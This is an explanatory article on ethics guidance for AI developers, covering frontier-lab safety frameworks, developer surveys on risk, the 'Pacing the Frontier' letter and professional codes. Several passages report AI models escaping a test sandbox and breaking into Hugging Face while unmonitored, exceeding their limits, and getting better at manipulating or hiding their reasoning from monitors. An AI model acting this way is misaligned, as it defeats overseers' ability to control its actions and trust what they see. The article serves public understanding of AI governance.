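# Ethical Codes and Guidance for People Who Build AI Systems

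## Who makes the decisions in AI development, and where ethical guidance enters

AI developers are the people whose work shapes an AI system: researchers who devise training methods, engineers who build and run the software, evaluators who test the result, product managers who decide what customers get, and the executives who direct them. Developers who doubt that their work is right or safe can look for ethical guidance in the codes of conduct that professional societies publish, or use company safety reviews and hotlines. Legislatures protect some employees who report dangers, and developers sometimes refuse work or organise among themselves. These options differ a good deal in how much they can change.

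Most attention goes to frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta. Few people in these companies make the most important decisions, so it helps to know at which stages of a model's development they make them.

### From research idea to public release

A model starts as an idea about training, such as new data, a different design, or a change of method. A researcher tries it on a small model and, if it works, argues for more computing power. Team leads can usually approve small experiments, but a full-scale run uses so much hardware that senior managers and executives choose which ideas get one. An ordinary researcher probably has more influence at this stage than at any later one, through what she proposes and how candidly she reports the results.

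Training then happens in two broad parts. First, software adjusts the model's parameters, an enormous set of internal numbers, until the model predicts text and other data well. Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. The product may be a chatbot or an agent, which uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. Executives normally decide whether a big training run continues. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. On-call staff have a narrower power to stop work. When OpenAI's monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that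 it is a false alarm, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, divides AI development into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 describes the document in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before each move to the next stage, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. During research, the model stays in sandboxes, closed computing environments that keep it off the internet. In internal deployment, employees start using it for real work outside the sandboxes, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk, although people outside the company may not hear of it until much later. Public release adds many more users,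 some of whom want to do harm, and OpenAI runs more tests beforehand, including tests by outside organisations for its most capable models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, assigns reviews to a Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by the company's leadership for one-year terms. Staff report what the model can do and what safeguards it has. The group reads the reports and recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards, but it can't block a release. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and may make it without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board may reverse them.

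Anthropic assigns the decision to people at about the same level of seniority. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, in-house experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Afterwards, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The policy requires approval from both bodies only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks that other companies' models already pose.

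Outsiders can find it hard to establish even who runs the tests. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Ordinary employees see only some of the relevant information. OpenAI's staff may request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Anthropic commits to giving the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to everyone with regular clearance. Access to the models and the methods behind them is more restricted. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, only authorised staff can access the parameters of unreleased models. Anthropic's online policy history (2026) includes an October 2024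 plan for several clearance levels, with permissions set by role. Such limits make theft and sabotage harder, but they also mean that an engineer may know her team ran a test badly and be unable to find out whether another team has already made up for it.

### The kinds of guidance

The table sets out the kinds of guidance and who is in a position to use each.

| Kind | What it is | Who can use it |
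|---|---|---|
| Professional code | A statement of duties that a professional society adopts for its members or its field | Anyone, member or not |
| Ethics review | An examination of a project, paper or product for harm to people and society, by someone other than its authors, before it goes ahead | Authors who submit their work, and the reviewers |
| Company safety review | A check of a model against the company's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards | Evaluators and safety staff supply evidence; executives decide |
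| Internal channel | A route inside the company for reporting a concern, including anonymous hotlines | Staff |
| Whistleblower law | Rules that forbid an employer to punish a person for certain disclosures of wrongdoing or danger | Depends on the statute, the person's job and the recipient of the report |
| Refusal and collective action | Declining a task, resigning, or pressing a demand together with colleagues | Anyone prepared to bear the consequences |
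| Control of the company | The power of founders, shareholders, boards and trusts to choose or overrule executives | People with seats or votes |

### Advice to a person and rules for an organisation

*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) explains how little there is to enforce the advice that professional codes give individuals in software. It compares software with medicine, an argument taken from the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt. Doctors train to a common standard, share the goal of restoring health, and can lose their licence for unethical practice. Nobody needs a licence to write software, and the two big professional bodies, the Association for Computing Machinery and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, cannot stop anyone from practising. The paper concludes that the industry needs regulation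 of its companies and its professionals. The contrast seems right, but licensing alone would leave a gap because it governs individual engineers, and no single engineer decides whether to release a frontier model.

Safety frameworks address the organisation that does make that decision. They began as voluntary promises, which a company can rewrite. Anthropic issued nine versions of its scaling policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and some of the changes were fundamental. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

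Legislation makes some of this harder to undo. GovAI counts eleven other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic, and describes the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI now has two frameworks. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of Californian and European law, and it uses the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach, including practices that go further than the law requires. OpenAI can revise the *Preparedness Framework* largely as it sees fit, but has less freedom to change the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

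All these rules bind the engineer's employer and leave her to notice and report breaches. OpenAI lets any employee report a possible violation of its framework. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, lets staff choose who receives them, and promises to protect staff from retaliation. Whistleblower law is unusual among these rules because it binds the organisation in order to protect the individual.

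### Why speed makes guidance hard to apply

By late 2026, frontier models could do things that few rules had anticipated in any detail. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. 日本時事新聞 reports that in November OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 agents working together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famously hard question about the equations of fluid flow.

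AI companies also use models in their own work. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models probe the sandboxes that contain its research, and in August it expected models to drive most of its security work soon. Anthropic's July policy includes a reporting rule for any model the company uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. An engineer may find that models did part of a piece of work and part of the checking.

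People write rules for the risks they can foresee. OpenAI wrote most of the *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. A later version reserves the label "Critical" for capabilities that could open a route to severe harm with no ready precedent. In that version, OpenAI expected to update the rules before any of its models reached that level. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, it still described the update as future work. Anthropic concedes in its own policy that it can't yet give specific details in advance about which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold.

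A model acquires its abilities through training rather than explicit programming, and the company discovers them through imperfect testing. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of capability tests as a lower bound, since better tools and techniques may later draw more out of the same model, so a test that finds nothing alarming is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement had become more subjective than the company would like.

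Companies tend to fit their precautions to the ability they expect a model to have. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring an unreleased model when it broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. One remedy is to require the argument for safety earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, 28 September 2026) proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration for now, because each new level of capability brings complexity that the last one lacked.

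Competition leaves less time for all this. Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which, if a careful company paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must then admit the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully raise the overall risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes Pachocki, who described "an incredible feeling of urgency to advance" and to prepare for the same development elsewhere.

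These statements describe incentives and don't measure how many days of testing are lost when a rival launches. Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance shows a small sign of time pressure on the tests themselves. The company had finished one set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That change could mean more care per test or fewer tests. Companies also sometimes slow down despite competition. OpenAI accepted "great cost and delays" to secure its research systems in the summer of 2026, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for pacing, meaning deliberate control over how fast the most advanced development proceeds, through joint action by the companies together with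 government intervention.

### An invented case

In this hypothetical case, an engineer works in California for a large frontier AI company. A week before the company plans to release a new model, she learns that tests of the model are running without monitoring. She tells her manager, who says that fixing this would delay the launch.

The gap is realistic. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that its monitoring had missed some training and other runs in which models used tools. The manager's objection also has some basis. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, and many of its paused workloads had to wait for engineers to move them to more secure systems.

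The engineer has no evidence that the model has done anything harmful, but without monitoring she has little basis for ruling it out. She doesn't know whether anyone above her manager has heard about the gap, or whether the people who will approve the release believe the monitoring was on.

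## What AI developers say they hope for and fear

Surveys and public statements give different pictures of what AI developers fear. Researchers who answered the largest recent survey had a wide range of worries and rarely named human extinction, while the best-known statements of 2026 came from insiders who fear losing control of what they build. People who run a survey choose whom to ask and put the same questions to everyone, but people who write essays or sign open letters choose themselves. Essays and open letters are therefore good evidence of what some developers believe, but not of how many agree.

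### What surveys have found

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey that their team at University College London ran in mid-2024. They wrote to people who had recently posted AI papers on a preprint server, where scientists share work before peer review. Of those who answered, 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two about equal and 9% saw more risks (Tech Brew, 2025). In a 2023 government survey of the British public, 28% saw more risks. The AI researchers surveyed were particularly hopeful about education and work.

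The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Alignment and control, the problem of getting AI to act as people intend, accounted for 4.0% of answers, and only 3.4% named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe such as human extinction.

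The research group AI Impacts has asked directly about extinction in its surveys since 2016. It repeated the survey in 2024, but its well-known figures are from 2023, and its *FAQ* describes the method behind them.

| | UCL | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| When | June–July 2024 | 2023 |
| Invited | 99,516 authors of preprints | About 20,000 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals |
| Answers analysed | 4,260 | 2,778 |
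| Response | About 4% of those invited (7.6% counting everyone who started) | 15% |
| Payment | None | $50 |
| Question about danger | The one thing that most worries you | The probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment |
| Result | 3.4% named existential risk | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question |

These results can both be true, because the UCL team learned which concern people put first, while AI Impacts learned how likely people thought one particular outcome was. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as her biggest worry, because she sees misinformation every day. People arguing about AI often wrongly use one number in place of the other.

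Many respondents to the 2023 survey had both hopes and fears. While 68% thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

Survey results can depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a Harvard event asked their audience nearly the same extinction question, the average answer was 50.5%. The average among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 was 16.2%. People who attend an event about AI risk are presumably more worried about it than most, but the later date and slightly different wording may also explain some of the gap.

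AI Impacts tried to avoid that sort of selection bias. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and it checked the answers of people who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so a large turnout of people already worried about AI can't explain the figure.

That check doesn't address the wording of the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part after reading them, objecting that many took the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. O'Donovan's team adds that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. AI Impacts replies that it doesn't regard the forecasts as reliable, but thinks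 they disprove the idea that nobody who works on AI is worried. That conclusion seems right. Someone who sees the word "extinction" on a form may write 5% to mean "small, but not nothing", and it would be a mistake to read the number as more precise than that.

The UCL survey also has weaknesses. The team wrote only in English and did not pay participants, and 77% of respondents came from universities and research organisations. The team also ran the survey before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so the 3.4% figure predates the developments that most alarmed the insiders in 2026.

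Later evidence is thinner. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees disagreed about when it would happen and how to govern it. Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That figure combines supporters of two very different policies, so it doesn't show how many favoured each.

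### Developers who think the dangers are overstated

One researcher answered the UCL question about worries with "Nothing, it's just a software." Few went that far, but others gave more serious arguments against alarm. About 5% worried most about hype, and a similar share about the public misunderstanding AI. One complained that people fail to recognise current systems as statistical methods with a fancy description. Another didn't fear a rogue superintelligence, but did fear what armed forces and profit-hungry corporations would do with much stupider machines. If these researchers are right, talk of extinction does some harm itself, because it distracts lawmakers from fraud, biased decisions and other damage AI already does.

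Some researchers also doubt that current methods will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 10% named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who agreed.

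People who work close to the technology aren't reliably more afraid of it. In the UCL survey, respondents at companies were more likely than academics to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. In the 2025 interviews, however, academics were more sceptical that AI could speed up its own development and produce explosive growth. These findings are compatible, since someone can expect very fast progress and still think most public fears are misplaced. The samples also differ, because many companies in the UCL survey presumably don't train frontier models.

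Doubts about AI's capability have become harder to defend. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September 2026 an OpenAI model had produced a proof for one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems, and OpenAI's leaders were openly talking about AGI. But a model's mathematical ability doesn't show that it will escape control, let alone kill everyone. And the argument that people are the main danger gets stronger as models improve, because a criminal can do more with a better one.

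### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, differed from these earlier letters in that more than a thousand employees signed it and asked a government for something specific.

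The signers say the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. They warn that automation could speed up progress until nobody understands or controls the results, and that society might then need to buy time. In their view, competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. They therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development deliberately, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. The tools would have to let rivals check that the others had really slowed.

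A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which probably helps explain the response. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatures at launch. There were 1,224 a day later, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. One OpenAI employee signed with a real name but appears only as "roon", an online pseudonym, because the organisers preferred it.

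In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reprints Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of each lab's staff who had signed the letter by the first evening. Trask counted the names on the website and took staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

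The great majority of employees hadn't signed. Some may disagree with the statement, and others may never have seen it or may dislike petitions, so the signing rates are weak evidence of what employees think. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than the workforce as a whole.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and Anthropic pointed to its own research on AI that improves itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Employees of both companies therefore took little risk by signing. The signatories from Meta arguably showed more conviction, because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly attacked this way of thinking on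 the same day.

Many signers added personal comments, which differ a good deal over what should happen next. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race towards an explosion of machine intelligence and wanted companies and countries to coordinate a slowdown. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but called it negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause, hoping that AI will help eliminate death and disease. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies themselves to start designing the mechanisms before the government acts.

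Xerxes, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a technical reason for this in a comment, writing that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but can't yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Solving that problem takes time and research, and a company can't simply buy a solution before its next launch.

### The arguments against pacing, and the replies

Some critics thought the statement far too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about advanced AI for many years, objected to phrases such as "emerging risks". He thought the public would picture escaped test models, while many signers had the end of humanity in mind. Thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it because it let people with quite different fears sign the same request. That is a reasonable trade for a petition, but the number of names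 shows only how many people support having the option to slow down, not how likely they think a disaster is.

Zuckerberg objected, describing the rival labs' discourse as "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and saying that tight control of AI would mean abandoning American values. A few days earlier, Microsoft, Nvidia and many other companies had published a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argued that outsiders can examine an open model and repair its flaws, whereas relying on a few closed models leaves the technology in few hands and creates single points of failure. OpenAI later signed that letter too. Supporting both pacing and open models isn't strictly inconsistent, since a government could limit how fast the largest training runs proceed and leave older models open. The two would conflict if pacing ever required companies to withhold their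 best models, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Some people also suspect that leading companies want rules that shut out competitors. The Next Web calls this an unproven charge that follows every safety letter from a big lab. The signers proposed no licence or size limit, so whether pacing would favour them depends on rules that nobody had written. Rules that kept companies in their current positions would certainly suit whoever was ahead. Karpf (2026) makes a similar point about Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granting that his concern may be genuine but noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and the signers largely agree, since they addressed their request to a government.

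Opponents raised China more than anything else. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US couldn't pause because the Chinese wouldn't. The signers had already conceded part of this by writing that countries, too, are under pressure not to slow down alone, which is why they asked for an international effort. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that some experts are thinking of a deal like nuclear arms control, with mutual limits and inspections. The disagreement is about whether such a deal is possible. Inspections that could verify a slowdown would answer Catalini's question, but without them the signers' plan would fail by their own reasoning.

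Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, found the request insincere and wrote of the chief executives, "They could just stop." The usual reply is that a company that stops alone lets a less careful one take the lead. That explains why a company might not stop for good, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August without waiting for a treaty. Competition also doesn't excuse a company's own poor safety work. Most employees have no power to stop anything, so Sinofsky's challenge applies to perhaps a few dozen of the signers.

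Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, made the most concrete accusation. He wrote that tech companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. That response doesn't address his point about audits, and it looks even more awkward alongside an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist had just published.

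### Pachocki's essay "An Alien Mind"

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 6 September 2026) gives one of the fullest accounts of what an insider fears and why. Pachocki expects AI to keep improving until it drives much of its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he doesn't think anyone is prepared for the consequences.

Pachocki's worry starts with training, which produces a system whose overall behaviour its developers can't fully explain. They then have to align it, which he divides into goal alignment, where the model tries to do what someone asks, and value alignment, where it acts on good principles even when its instructions are unclear or the situation is unfamiliar. He considers value alignment more important in the long run, because stronger models will keep meeting situations that their training didn't cover.

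He describes two ways to teach good behaviour and finds weaknesses in both. Developers can reward a model for following written principles, but the lesson may not carry over to cases nobody thought to include. During the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits they should have respected. Developers can instead have a model learn from examples of good conduct, but if they then train it hard enough on difficult goals, it may learn to find good-sounding reasons for whatever achieves them.

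Since neither method is dependable, OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring its models. Its reasoning models write out intermediate thoughts, which the company tries not to reward or punish, so that training gives a model no direct reason to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that this check is weakening. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and actions that developers do have to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Each year, an engineer like the one in the invented case may see less of what a model is doing by reading its reasoning.

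Pachocki thinks the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI, but he adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Bores accused OpenAI of lobbying against outside auditing.

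In the essay, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the company directs its research towards self-improving AI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Yet he doubts that the field should choose to make research much faster, and he wants the world to be able to slow this work down. OpenAI published a progress report on automated research alongside the essay. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher had reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. But automation was far from complete. People still set the priorities and judged the results, and in over half of the four-to-eight-hour jobs that agents completed successfully, a person had needed to step in at least once.

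Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. He was defending Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned over the AI race, though he also thought Anthropic was trying its best. His estimate is a personal judgement, like the answers to the AI Impacts survey, but he works on the problem full time and most of the survey's respondents don't.

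### What the builders hope for

People who issue such warnings and go on building AI usually have a strong idea of what it could do for humanity. Amodei set out his in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He later summarised it in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a picture of a civilisation that has dealt with the risks and uses powerful AI with skill and compassion. He expected large advances in biology, neuroscience, economic development, peace, and work and meaning. He wrote the earlier essay partly because he thought both the enthusiasts and the safety advocates had failed to give people anything inspiring to fight for.

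Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He has personal reasons to hope for this. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. If he is right, every year of delay would leave people to die of diseases that AI might have cured. But Amodei's company sells AI, and his forecast goes well beyond what the UCL survey can support, since the survey found only general optimism about AI's benefits.

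Amodei nevertheless concludes in the same essay that companies must improve their models more slowly, so that work on the risks can catch up. He had long presented Anthropic as a middle way between leaving AI to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly fast. By September he thought this middle way needed more caution than before, partly because progress had sped up so much since the summer. In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice, with a fixed chance of disaster.

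This is the most useful idea in these essays for someone who works on AI, because it means the size of the danger depends partly on her own conduct. It is also somewhat convenient for the companies, because it can justify building almost anything as long as the builders believe they are the careful ones. Pachocki's hopes are more practical. He mentions new therapies and material abundance, and he is proud that ChatGPT gives people useful information about their health. But he wants people to focus mostly on the next few years.

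### After the statements

The calls for pacing gained some unlikely support. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and the computer scientist Dawn Song, who also works for Meta, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

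Ideas for oversight were already circulating in Washington. Amodei had suggested an agency, modelled on the one that regulates aviation, that could test frontier models and halt a dangerous release. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, wanted a body to review models before launch. Companies that agreed to slow down would also face a legal problem, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust as one of the difficulties when he signed "Pacing the Frontier".

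The Trump administration rejected a slowdown. President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", though he said the government could put some guardrails in place. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, which may account for much of the range.

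On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had disclosed a delay in Anthropic's training. A delay at one company doesn't slow its rivals, and governments would still have to build the international tools that the employees had asked for in July.

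## What professional codes ask of AI developers

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked a government to act, but professional codes set out what the individual developer owes the public, her employer and her colleagues, whatever governments do. The four that matter most for AI are those of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a code for software engineers that the ACM wrote with the IEEE's Computer Society, and the code of the AAAI, the AI researchers' society. The AAAI adapted its code from the ACM's.

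All four codes put the public's interests ahead of the employer's. They predate ChatGPT, so a developer at a frontier AI company has to work out for herself how they apply to much of her work.

### The ACM Code and its AI version

The ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct (2018) is meant for anyone whose use of computing has an impact, including students and teachers. ACM requires its members to commit to ethical conduct. The Code always puts the public good first, but it doesn't rank employers, clients and the profession against one another.

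Under Clause 1.2, on avoiding harm, if an assigned task causes unintended harm, those responsible must undo or reduce it as far as they can, even if they were only following instructions. Developers must also report any sign of a risk that might lead to harm. If leaders don't act, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, but developers should examine the situation carefully first, because a mistaken report can also do damage.

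Clause 2.5 directly addresses machine learning, calling for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing its risks. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, developers must keep reassessing the system as it changes in use, or not deploy it. This requirement fits frontier models well because companies discover many of a model's abilities only by testing it after training. The clause doesn't specify whether "deployed" includes internal deployment. Since internal deployment also carries risks, it is probably safer to assume that it does.

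Clause 1.3 requires full disclosure of a system's abilities, limitations and potential problems to "the appropriate parties". An evaluator who suspects that her test was too weak to reveal a dangerous ability should therefore tell the people relying on the result. Under clause 2.6, she must also admit when she lacks the expertise for a task, and use her own ethical judgement as the final guide in deciding whether to take it on.

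The AAAI adopted its version in January 2019. Most of it is the ACM's text with "AI professional" in place of "computing professional", and it adds no duties specific to AI in the clauses on harm, risk or honesty. One change weakens the original: the ACM allows the use of personal information only for legitimate ends and without violating anyone's rights, while the AAAI requires only that the use comply with applicable law. A developer who collects people's posts to train a model in a country with weak privacy law could meet the AAAI's requirement and still breach the ACM's.

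### The Software Engineering Code and the IEEE Code

The Software Engineering Code, still in its 1999 version on the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics* page, has the clearest order of duties. Engineers must act in the public interest. They must also serve their client and employer and advance the profession's reputation, but only in ways consistent with the public interest. Their own interests come last, since they may not promote them at the expense of their profession, client or employer.

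Under clause 1.03 of this code, an engineer may approve software only if she has a well-founded belief that it is safe and has passed appropriate tests. A lack of evidence of danger isn't enough, which matters for frontier models because their developers often can't rule a danger out. Clause 6.07 forbids false, speculative or vacuous claims about software, which would cover a good deal of AI marketing.

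The code also puts some of the burden on managers, who have more power than the engineers. They must not ask an engineer to breach the code, and they must not punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project.

The IEEE Code is much shorter. Members agree to hold public safety, health and welfare paramount, to disclose dangers promptly and to be realistic in their claims. They also promise to improve public understanding of new technologies, including "intelligent systems", and not to retaliate against people who report violations. The code contains no general duty of loyalty to an employer and no clause on trade secrets, so it avoids some conflicts between duties to employers and duties to the public.

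| Code | Date of text | What comes first | Confidentiality | Reporting danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 2018 | The public good | Applies unless the information is evidence of a breach of law, of an organisation's rules or of the Code | Report risks; whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders don't act |
| AAAI | 2019 | The public good | As in the ACM Code | As in the ACM Code |
| Software Engineering | 1999 | The public interest, then client and employer | Applies where consistent with the public interest and the law | Disclose actual or potential danger to appropriate persons or authorities |
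| IEEE | 2020 | Public safety, health and welfare | No clause on employers' secrets | Disclose dangers promptly |

The computing societies have fallen behind other engineers in revising their codes. In February 2026 the Engineering Council and the Royal Academy of Engineering added a principle on responsibility for the future of technology and society to their joint statement of ethical principles for British engineers (Engineering Council, 2026). The Institution of Civil Engineers overhauled its code in April, citing the rise of AI as one of the reasons (ICE, 2026). The ACM had a presidential task force on its Code in 2024, but this does not seem to have led to a new version by December 2026.

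### When duties conflict

The sharpest conflict is between confidentiality and warning people. Developers often learn about a danger from information they have promised to keep secret. Clause 1.7 of the ACM Code allows them to disclose confidential information that is evidence of a violation, but only to "appropriate authorities", and they should consider whether the disclosure is consistent with the rest of the Code. A regulator might well qualify, but a journalist probably doesn't. The Code gives no guidance for cases where no authority is responsible for the problem.

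The Software Engineering Code resolves this conflict more firmly in favour of the public, because it requires confidentiality only where this is consistent with the public interest. Clause 2.09 also allows engineers to act against their employer's interests when a higher ethical concern is at stake, provided they inform the employer or another appropriate authority of that concern.

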